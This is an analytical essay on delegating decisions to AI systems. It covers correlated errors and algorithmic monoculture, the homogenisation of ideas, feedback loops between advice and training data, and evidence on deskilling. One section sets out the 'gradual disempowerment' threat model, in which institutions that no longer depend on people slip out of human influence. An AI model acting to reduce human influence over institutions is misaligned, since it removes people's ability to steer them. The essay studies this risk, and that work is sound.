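Suppose 1,000 small firms need to know whether a new tax rule applies to them, and any adviser has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If each firm has its own accountant and the accountants make mistakes independently, about 50 firms will get bad advice. The standard deviation is about 7, so the number will almost always be between 30 and 70.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms ask the same AI system about the rule, and it gives either all of them the right answer or all of them the wrong one. There is a 95% chance that no firm gets bad advice and a 5% chance that every firm does. The average number of firms that get bad advice is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 218.

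Most real cases are somewhere in between. If *n* decisions each have a probability *p* of being wrong, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

variance of the number of errors = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

This describes the independent accountants when ρ = 0 and the single adviser when ρ = 1. A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in any one pair of firms, raises the standard deviation from 7 to 23. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 69, so the 1,000 decisions vary, in proportion, about as much as 10 independent ones would. The effect grows with scale, and for a million decisions, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation 100 times what it would be without correlation.

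A wider spread matters because courts, insurers and tax inspectors can cope with 50 confused firms every year but perhaps not with 1,000 at once. An insurer can cover many separate risks with modest reserves, but it needs far more money if every client may claim in the same week. Second opinions also lose their value. A firm that consults three independent accountants and follows the majority reduces its risk of error from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If all three accountants get their answer from the same AI system, the firm pays for three opinions but its risk is still 5 per cent.

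Human advisers also make correlated mistakes. Accountants study the same textbooks, and for centuries European doctors agreed that bleeding a feverish patient would help. AI systems don't always fail together, because users phrase their questions differently, one model can give several answers to the same question, and people can consult rival models. The two sides therefore disagree about how correlated the errors are (ρ), which researchers can measure. One correction to a shared error can also reach everyone, as it could in print.

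### A better adviser that makes everyone worse off

Correlation alone doesn't change the average number of errors. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any of the people it replaces. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer has planted the same variety, but their result holds even without a comparable shock.

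In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or buy a ranking from the only company that sells one. Recruiters make independent mistakes, but the purchased ranking is the same for both firms. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of ranking errors, which Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the probability of a ranking by a fixed factor. Suppose this factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. On average, the firms' two hires are worth 12.41 in total if both firms use recruiters and 12.39 if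 both use the algorithm.

The total falls because the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list. If the best candidate is ranked far too low on the list, both firms miss her, which happens in 12.4 per cent of cases. With two recruiters, both miss her in 11.6 per cent of cases, because the second may spot what the first missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. Under the conditions of their theorem, the committee should fill one post, then meet the next day to make a new ranking of the remaining candidates.

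Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor uses the algorithm, a firm can expect 6.19 from using it too and 6.14 from using a recruiter. If the competitor uses a recruiter, the firm can expect 6.41 from the algorithm and 6.21 from a recruiter. Yet when both use the algorithm, each gets 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 each would get if both used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down everyone's journey.

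The loss in this example is only about 0.2 per cent. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and a different model of error, it is about 4 per cent. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and under one common ranking model, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

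Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a better shared adviser can do harm, but not that hiring algorithms are doing much harm now. They add that a small, steady loss would be hard to notice because nothing dramatic happens. Rejected candidates may notice sooner, since an applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates can be turned down by every employer that uses it. These effects are not unique to AI, because a school examination that every employer uses could also produce them.

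### Whether people's work becomes more alike

Language models extend the worry about monoculture from rankings to ideas, arguments and plans. Researchers call a loss of variety across people homogenisation, and it can happen even if each person's work improves. Suppose ten people each suggest uses for an empty shop. Working alone, they might think of four uses each and 30 different ones between them. With a chatbot, they might think of six each but only 22 different ones between them, which would leave the town with fewer options.

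Experiments have found roughly this pattern. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT users individually came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite three controlled studies from that year with similar results for ideas, stories and other writing. They also mention that words typical of language models have spread into academic papers and podcasts. That is evidence that AI influences how people express themselves, though using a chatbot's vocabulary is different from letting it make a decision.

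Much of the other research is less relevant to delegation than it seems. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), most studies of variety compare text that AI produced alone with text that people wrote alone, so it compares essays students wrote with AI help against both, and tries different ways of prompting. The essays written with AI help matter most here, because a student who argues with a chatbot's draft may write something less like her classmates' essays than a student who copies it.

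Dong and Yakura (2026) make a stronger claim in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They argue that differences among people produce a collective creativity that language models can neither imitate nor sustain. If they are right, a group that has lost variety can't get it back by asking a model for more ideas.

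Work can become more similar without getting worse. If ten doctors who prescribed ten different antibiotics all switch to the right one, their patients are better off. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI can improve poor decisions, and that it may increase variety by giving people access to information they couldn't get before. Experiments on stories and ideas support the premise that people who share an adviser become more alike, but they don't measure whether those people also make the same mistakes.

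### When advice comes back as data

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's main concern is that new language models could learn partly from the advice of earlier ones. Developers train these models on records of what people write and do, and people may increasingly write and do what a model suggested.

This differs from model collapse, the known problem that a model loses information about rare cases when developers train it repeatedly on other models' output. Developers can reduce model collapse by keeping older data, filtering out machine-written text or paying people to write something new. But suppose a popular chatbot tends to advise young couples to keep separate bank accounts, and many follow the advice and later describe their arrangements on forums in their own words. A filter for machine-written text won't remove those posts, because people wrote them. Paying couples to write new accounts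 of married life won't help much either if they have been taking the same advice.

A simple model shows how such a loop could produce a threshold shift. Assume that 55 per cent of couples would choose separate accounts on their own, that a fraction *d* follow the chatbot instead, and that the chatbot recommends whatever most couples did in its training data. The share of couples with separate accounts then becomes 0.55(1 − *d*) + *d* if most couples in the data had separate accounts, and 0.55(1 − *d*) if most had joint accounts. When *d* is 5 per cent, most couples end up with separate accounts whatever the starting point. Once *d* exceeds about 9 per cent, whichever arrangement starts as the majority remains so. At 20 per cent, the share with separate accounts settles at 64 per cent in a society that starts with mostly separate accounts and 44 per cent in one that starts with mostly joint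 accounts, although couples in both would choose the same way without advice.

The numbers are invented, and the effect would be weaker with a real chatbot that tailored its advice to each couple. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that no one has yet studied the full loop, from advice to behaviour to new training data and back. They also concede that existing surveys mostly measure whether people consult AI, or say they would, and don't yet establish that many people delegate consequential decisions to it. Han and colleagues point to a similar but better-documented loop, in which a recommender system shapes its users' interests and then learns from those interests.

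Print also created a feedback loop, in which what people read affected what they thought, and that affected what printers chose to print. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think language models differ from print in speed, scale and visibility. Printing took generations to change public opinion and much of the evidence survives in libraries, whereas people talk to chatbots mostly in private and their opinions may change within months or years. These are differences of degree, but in the model above, such a difference in *d* is enough to change how the system behaves.

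### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from individual delegators to whole societies. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or by boycotting a company, and the systems can't work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because we "have never seen its absence".

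A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it because someone pays her to work. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and they would have less influence over what companies produce.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, so they have reason to educate the population and keep it reasonably content. They also need police and soldiers, who come from that population and can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison has limits. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the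 oil and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries.

Ideas depend on people to produce them and pass them on, which limits how much harm an idea can do. A doctrine that ruins everyone who believes it eventually runs out of believers. If AI systems also produced and passed on ideas, a harmful idea could survive without human believers.

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system could do exactly what its owner asks. They expect competition to drive the shift to AI, because a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. A person takes years to train, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy a trained AI system. People may also stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and gives employers another reason to use AI. This part of the argument depends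 on both scale and judgement, because a machine that could do only arithmetic would not affect most jobs, and a brilliant system that nobody could copy would replace only a few people.

The state could respond by taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by these taxes would no longer depend on its citizens' work, while the citizens would depend on the government for their income. They might be rich and still have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", and reserve "absolute disempowerment" for a future in which people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. They argue that the loss of influence could become irreversible, which would make it a regime shift with hysteresis.

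Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* sums up Amodei's views on jobs by calling AI a "general labor substitute" rather than a substitute for particular jobs, since it may also be able to do the jobs that replace those lost. According to thezvi, Amodei's reasons include AI's speed, breadth and ability to fill in its own gaps, and he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

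A few months later he sounded closer to the continuity view. Fortune (2026) reported his suggestion that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people may spend all their time on the remaining 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could strain the economy in unusual ways. Even if he is right about productivity, employers will need fewer people unless customers want ten times as much of the product.

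*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is a serious weakness in the forecast, because if AI stays unreliable at a tenth of the tasks in every office, employers will still need people, who can complain, resign and strike. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' explanation of why institutions have served people in the past, which could be correct even if AI never becomes good enough to test it.

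### Firms and bureaucracies already combine scale and judgement

A tax office or a large bank makes millions of decisions, many of which require judgement. If such institutions already belong in the bottom right cell of the table, AI isn't the first thing to combine scale with intelligence. This is a good objection, and it follows naturally from comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies.

Supporters of the regime-shift view can reply that institutions are made of people, who act as safeguards. Suppose a ministry issues a rule that accidentally cuts off benefits for everyone who looks after a disabled relative. Some of its 5,000 officials will notice. One asks her manager whether this can be right, another finds an excuse to delay the letters, and a third calls a newspaper. The ministry operates at a large scale, but each official judges the rule separately. If copies of one AI system sent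 the letters, they might all apply the rule without comment.

Officials who have the power to refuse often don't use it. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters over shortfalls reported by its faulty accounting software, Horizon. Many employees, lawyers and judges could have refused to believe the program, but for years too few did. The Ming emperors could also have rejected their secretaries' drafts. The power to refuse matters only to the extent that people are willing to use it, so a fair comparison is between AI and actual bureaucracies, including their cowardice and inertia.

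People also decide whether to deploy AI systems. A company sells the model, and a ministry or a hospital chooses to use it. Both seller and buyer have managers whom a court can summon, and a patient can sue the hospital without knowing how the software works. On this account, AI is one more machine inside an accountable institution, and the fourth premise, that answerability is lost, is wrong.

A claimant may still get compensation, but usually only after the harm has happened and somebody has traced the cause. Liability gives the ministry a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't replace the 5,000 people who might have noticed one before the letters went out. Kulveit and colleagues would add that competition encourages institutions to remove those people. So some people are still answerable for now, but there are fewer of them, and whether they can find mistakes in an AI system's work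 is a separate problem. The concern that delegates are becoming alike is harder to answer, because a court order can't make copies of one system independent of each other.

### Whether the two factors multiply or merely add up

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous guest post on a policy blog, criticises a common move in arguments of this type. Whenever a sceptic cites a precedent, someone replies that AI will be capable enough to make it irrelevant. The system under discussion always lies in the future, so no evidence can count against the claim. A commenter who claimed to be an AI agent answered that the same doubt applies to anyone confident that AI resembles earlier technologies. That is fair, but it shows only that neither side knows who is right. Supporters of the joint argument can do better by saying what they would expect to observe if scale and judgement interact.

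Two factors interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose researchers could score the harm per thousand decisions in each cell of the table, and found 1 with neither factor, 3 with judgement alone and 4 with scale alone. Judgement would then add 2 points and scale would add 3. If the factors merely add up, the score with both would be 6, and the continuity view would be right that AI brings two old problems together. A score of 15 would mean that the combination causes 9 points of harm beyond the factors' separate effects. The score has to be per decision because total harm grows with the number of users even if nothing else changes.

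Correlated errors alone don't show that scale and intelligence together create a new condition. A misprint in a table that 1,000 navigators use produces errors as strongly correlated as any from an AI system, so scale is enough to explain why errors spread more widely. Delegating judgement, however, could change how long an error goes uncorrected. A navigator who doubts a printed logarithm can recalculate it and know for certain whether the book is wrong. A firm that doubts an AI system's reading of a tax rule needs a second interpretation, and it may not find an independent one if most accountants now consult the same system.

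If scale and intelligence interact, the effect should therefore show up in the number of decisions an error affects before someone corrects it. Shared tools should do well on this measure because any of their many users can catch a mistake that is easy to check, and individual human advisers should do well because their mistakes stay local. If shared advisers with wide judgement do much worse than either of these cases would suggest, the two factors multiply. Researchers could test this by planting errors in routine calculations and in open-ended advice, giving people either one common adviser or several, and counting how many decisions go wrong before anyone objects.

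An experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares people who write without AI, with one general assistant and with a pair of specialised assistants, and measures how much their ideas differ. If a common adviser causes convergence, the writers with two assistants should differ more from one another than those with one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno predict that, in larger populations, decisions will converge most where a few companies supply the models, the models give similar advice and people have little access to other expertise. They expect the effect to weaken where people can easily challenge the advice or get advice elsewhere.

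Updates to popular models offer a natural experiment. If unrelated firms begin making the same new mistake the week a developer updates a model, their errors have a common source, and researchers can measure how long the firms take to notice. The argument that scale and intelligence together create a new condition would be much weaker if such mistakes were no more correlated than those of accountants who had read the same textbook, or if a rival model caught them about as often as a second accountant catches the first one's mistakes.

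## Whether handing over reasoning differs from handing over memory and arithmetic

Delegation may also change the person who delegates, even if nobody else uses the same adviser. Sailors forgot how to navigate by the stars and clerks forgot how to do mental arithmetic, but most managed well enough. Supporters of the regime-shift view think people could now lose something more important, because a language model can do the reasoning that earlier tools left to their users.

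In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left "the composition of thought" to the person, whereas generative AI can take over the composition too and, unlike a calculator, adapts to its user. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

### What earlier tools left to the user

Suppose a café wants 20 kilos of a coffee blend that costs £12 a kilo, and it has beans at £9 and at £17. To work out the quantities, a student must see that the weights add up to 20 kilos and the costs to £240. If she calls the weight of the cheaper beans *x*, she can write 9*x* + 17(20 − *x*) = 240. Solving this is routine and gives 12.5 kilos of the cheaper beans and 7.5 of the more expensive ones. Paper stores her intermediate results, and a calculator multiplies 17 by 20, but neither is much use to a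 student who can't set up the equation. A chatbot can set it up, solve it and write out an explanation.

It is more defensible to say that no earlier tool could compose in nearly every subject than to say that no earlier tool could compose at all. Route-finding devices choose the driver's steps, and phone apps were solving photographed equations years before ChatGPT. Both claims apply only to tools, since people have always been able to get other people to compose things for them. The Ming emperors' secretaries wrote whole replies, and a pupil could pay an older boy to do his homework.

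Kirschner distinguishes offloading, which is storage, from outsourcing, which hands over the thinking, but this distinction doesn't separate AI from everything that came before. He first lists calculators among the tools that don't think for people, then gives them as an example of outsourcing, along with GPS and the phone's list of numbers. The distinction is hard to apply because what counts as the thinking depends on what the user is trying to learn. Multiplication is the thinking for a nine-year-old who is learning to multiply, but a chore for an engineer. Kirschner separates AI from calculators better when he says that a calculator carries out operations the user specifies, while AI decides which operations to perform. This is close to the difference between closed and open delegation.

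Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, distinguishes carrying out a step from governing the task, which means setting the goal and the standards, choosing the next step and making the final judgement. A student can let a chatbot do all the algebra and still govern the task, or write every word of an essay herself while following a line of argument that the chatbot proposed. Ru offers a theory and no data, but the distinction explains why the amount of AI use is a poor guide to what someone has given up. Ru thinks the new element is that one system can take part in several stages of the same task, from stating the problem to judging the answer.

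### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The person stops reasoning, unlike in what they call offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole.

They tested this with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose whether to use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer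 on the others, each with a short explanation.

People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with the chatbot available got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

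The 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people were most likely to reach anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure. People chose to open the chatbot on only 53 per cent of those questions, so if an unopened chatbot had no effect, the drop where they did open it was about 27 points, which is still a lot of harm.

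Two more experiments varied the conditions. In the second, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question, which lowered their scores but did not change the pattern. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without money or feedback. The combination more than doubled the rejection rate, but participants who received it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

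Across all the experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong gave its answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In 19.7 per cent they overruled it and answered correctly, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading, and in the rest they overruled it but were still wrong. Shaw and Nave were inferring a state of mind from an answer, so someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered.

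The age of the model matters little here, because the experimenters chose its mistakes. A bigger limitation in judging whether this behaviour is new is that no group had a doctored calculator, a misleading website or a confident human adviser. People deferred to machines before chatbots existed. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, for example when estimating a quantity from a picture. Shaw and Nave have shown that many people adopt a machine's reasoning without much resistance, but those people might have copied from a printed answer sheet just as readily. Shaw and Nave's experiments also lasted a single session and did not test whether anyone's ability declined afterwards.

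### Calculators, search engines and navigation devices

The evidence on calculators is the most extensive and reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of calculator use in schools, Hembree and Dessart (1986), which combined 79 studies, and Ellington (2003), which combined 54. Both found that students' operational and problem-solving skills generally improved.

Both results have qualifications that matter for the comparison with AI. Hembree and Dessart looked at calculators used alongside ordinary teaching and found an exception in fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Ellington found clear gains when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though she found no sign of harm. A test that allows calculators is a fair measure of what students can do with them,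 but it can't detect the loss of unaided skill that critics worry about.

The best-known study of search engines is much weaker than its reputation suggests. Sparrow and colleagues (2011) reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. Parts of the study have repeatedly failed to replicate, and Margondai and colleagues cite it only as history. The Social Sciences Replication Project of 2018 failed to replicate an experiment on whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers, but it did not repeat the more relevant experiment, in which people typed in facts that they believed the computer would either save or erase.

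The general idea has better support than the famous study. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports considerable evidence that people who can store information externally while learning are less likely to recall it later, partly because they put in less effort. This is a loss of particular facts and doesn't show that anyone's memory has got worse in general.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested how well 50 regular drivers could navigate virtual environments. Drivers who had used GPS more over their lives did worse without it. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of them, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning the layout of places. The drivers chose how much to use GPS, so poor navigators may have relied on it more. The heavy users did not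 report a worse sense of direction to begin with, which is some evidence against that explanation, but 13 people are too few to settle it.

Evidence from aviation is hard to reconcile with the claim that older machines left reasoning alone. According to Margondai and colleagues, Casner and others found in 2014 that pilots who relied on automation mostly kept their manual flying skills but became less aware of the situation and worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The autopilot had taken over a closed task, yet the pilots' reasoning still declined, much as Bainbridge had predicted for plant operators. A machine can therefore weaken its user's judgement without composing anything, because the user gets less practice.

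### Learning mathematics with AI

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on AI and school mathematics. About 1,000 high-school students practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 (released in 2023), with a specially designed AI tutor, or without AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), students with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better than the group without AI during practice, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI.

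The specially designed tutor checked what students knew and tried to fill the gaps without giving them the answers. Cash and colleagues point out that students who had used it did no worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI. The students who did worse had also used a language model, so the harm came from letting the model solve the problems for them.

The experiment lasted one semester. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect over a longer period in records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They couldn't see who was using AI, so they compared two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem, such as the one about coffee, into a chatbot in seconds. A problem that requires her to read a graph and move points on the screen is much harder to hand over. If AI was changing how students worked, the time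 they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

In 3.2 million records of students learning topics between 2015 and 2025, the relative fall over eleven quarters was 26.9 per cent for college students, 31.3 per cent for high-school students and 9.0 per cent for middle-school students. Fifth graders, who are about ten, showed no detectable change. Rismanchian and colleagues then examined 12.2 million response times from a placement test that decides which mathematics course new college students may take. Time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6 per cent in unsupervised sittings but didn't change in supervised ones. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

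To find out whether students had learned less, the researchers used a smaller set of 6,698 answers from supervised sittings, on questions that the software had assigned at random. The odds of getting a word problem right, relative to a graph problem, fell by about 25 per cent over the eleven quarters, though the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. A fall of 25 per cent would lower a student's chance of success from 60 to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised sittings the odds rose by 85 per cent, which would raise the same student's chance from 60 to about 74 per cent.

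Most rival explanations, such as a change in the curriculum, would have moved supervised and unsupervised results in the same direction. But two causes together could still produce this pattern. Students might have become worse at reading long questions for an unrelated reason, while AI raised their unsupervised scores. The study-time records and test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can show that the students who hurried through practice were the ones who later failed. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

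The models became far stronger over those three years, from the first ChatGPT to the systems of 2025. That should have made the effect larger, because a student who pastes in a problem is now more likely to get the right answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a more accurate chatbot would have improved the participants' scores. But a correct answer can harm someone who is trying to learn as much as a wrong one, because either way she has skipped the practice.

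A newer experiment did not find the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) recruited 704 British adults in August 2026 to practise arithmetic with fractions and then take a test without help. Some practised with an assistant based on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. They got 62 per cent of the test questions right, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this comparison involved only 283 people, so the margin of error was too wide to rule out a real loss.

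Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did less damage because it offered only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. Fewer than 40 per cent of the people who had it without further prompting ever asked, whereas in Bastani's experiment most conversations with the unrestricted chatbot contained a request for a solution. Among everyone who had the assistant, asking for the full answer on 10 percentage points more of the practice questions was associated with 32 per cent lower odds of getting a test question right. This correlation may not be causal, because less confident people asked for more answers, and although the researchers adjusted for confidence, they had not tested people's skill with fractions beforehand.

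Some participants also got feedback after each question on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. This roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised later test scores compared with people who had the assistant without feedback, although the difference in scores was only just statistically significant. Rewarding people with points for relying less on the assistant reduced their use of it but didn't improve their learning.

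### Doctors and essay writers

The most discussed evidence on skills that people already have comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, looking only at examinations done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

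The study can't establish that the doctors lost skill, though a fall of a fifth in so short a time would be alarming if they had. It covered nineteen doctors, and Margondai and colleagues report that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if doctors had become worse at seeing them.

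Even if the doctors did lose skill, this is weak evidence that language models differ from earlier tools. The examinations took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the software only recognised one kind of object in an image, without composing anything. It was closer to an alarm in the chemical plants Bainbridge described than to a chatbot, so a loss of skill would be another case of older automation having that effect.

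Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at composition. They used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, a third with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third without help. Activity in different parts of the brain was most closely coordinated in people who wrote unaided and least closely in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83 per cent of them couldn't accurately quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

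With about 18 people in each group, 83 per cent means 15 people. The study is a preprint, and Margondai and colleagues call it suggestive at most, because other researchers have documented problems with its analysis and reporting in a published comment. The findings are also less surprising than they sound. A politician who has just read out someone else's speech might not be able to quote it either, and a brain doing less of a task should show less activity related to it. Neither result shows that the writers were worse at writing afterwards.

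Melumad and Yun (2025) came closer to testing the disputed claim, because they compared AI with an older tool and then took both away. As Cash and colleagues describe the experiment, people learned about a topic through either a Google search or an AI system, then wrote advice for a friend from memory. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and knew less at the end. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and raters judged it less helpful. Melumad and Yun argue that this was because Google users had to open several pages and combine the information themselves, while AI users received a summary.

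This supports the view that handing over composition does more harm than handing over the search for information. But an encyclopaedia article is also a summary that someone else composed. If people who read a good article gave advice as thin as the AI users did, the cause would be relying on a summary, and AI would only have made summaries available on any subject at any time.

### Specific skills and basic abilities

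Cash and colleagues expect AI to damage skills but doubt it will damage what they call basic cognitive abilities. A skill is something a person learns to do, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. A basic ability is a general capacity that many skills draw on, such as selective attention or working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. People acquire and keep skills through practice, so handing over all the practice will "almost certainly" interfere with learning them.

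Cash and colleagues are optimistic about basic abilities mainly because these are hard to change. People who train on memory puzzles get better at those puzzles but not much better at other things. If hours of extra practice don't improve working memory, less practice may not reduce it. However, an ability that is hard to improve isn't necessarily hard to damage. Cash and colleagues mention that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether years of reliance on AI, especially from early childhood, could do so too.

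A meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) covered 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. The technology may not be the cause, since healthy people may be more willing and able to use computers. The result is still good evidence against the fear that digital devices in general harm cognition, but it is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of these people spent their lives with technology that couldn't write for them.

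Reasoning may not belong on the safe side of this division. Working memory helps a student solve the coffee problem, but she must also have learned to turn a description into an equation. People also learn to build an argument, spot a missing premise and plan an essay. These are skills by Cash and colleagues' definition, so their optimism about basic abilities doesn't apply here. They are also unusually broad skills. Someone who never learned to build an argument is at a disadvantage in law, politics, medicine and disputes with a landlord, which is a much wider loss than forgetting how to do long division.

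### Who had already learned the skill

A direct comparison between calculators and chatbots is misleading because people usually met them at different stages of learning. Schools mostly taught arithmetic by hand before introducing calculators, or at least alongside them. A student today may have a chatbot on her phone while she is learning to set up her first equation. This matters because people can often relearn a skill they have lost faster than others can learn it for the first time. If calculators turn out to be harmless and chatbots harmful, the difference could be due to when people started using them rather than to the tools themselves.

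| Study | Had users already learned the skill? | Performance without the tool | Main weakness for this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators (Hembree and Dessart; Ellington) | Partly, in ordinary lessons | Mostly no loss; possible loss in fourth grade | Many tests allowed calculators |
| GPS (Dahmani and Bohbot) | Probably, as adult drivers | Worse among heavy users | No random assignment |
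| Colonoscopy software (Budzyń and colleagues) | Yes | Detection fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent | Different patients before and after |
| Chatbot, fractions (Maier and colleagues) | Mostly, at school | No clear loss | Few people asked for full answers |
| Chatbot, school mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | No | Exam scores 17 per cent lower | No comparison with an older tool |
| AI, college mathematics (Rismanchian and colleagues) | Partly | Odds of success about 25 per cent lower | AI use not observed |

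The fourth-grade exception for calculators fits the idea that timing matters, since those pupils were still learning the arithmetic that the machine did for them. So does the contrast between Bastani's students, who were learning new material, and Maier's adults, who had learned fractions years earlier. But the two experiments also differed in how easily people could get a full answer. Maier and colleagues also say that an experiment by Liu and others, which used fractions too, found lower scores after practice with AI. If the results on doctors and drivers hold up, prior learning does not give complete protection. Cash and colleagues list the effect of a person's initial skill level among the unanswered questions.

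Whether people get a tool before or after they learn the skill it replaces may be part of what distinguishes AI from a calculator, though researchers should control for this timing in experiments. A school can keep calculators away from children until they know their arithmetic, which most do by the age of eleven or twelve. There is no such age for AI, because it can also write essays, translate Latin, prove theorems and draft contracts, and a student is always a beginner at something it can do. For example, a 25-year-old trainee lawyer is still learning to draft contracts, just as a nine-year-old is still learning to multiply.

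### What a fair comparison would need

Rismanchian and colleagues write that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines did not cause the decline in retained knowledge that they attribute to AI, but they don't cite a study that measured the effect of those earlier tools in the same way. To do that, researchers would have to teach the same skill to similar people and assign the tools at random. One group could practise the coffee problem and others like it without help, another with a calculator, a third with worked solutions in the back of the book, a fourth with a search engine, and a fifth with a chatbot. Every group would then take the same test without tools, immediately and again some months later.

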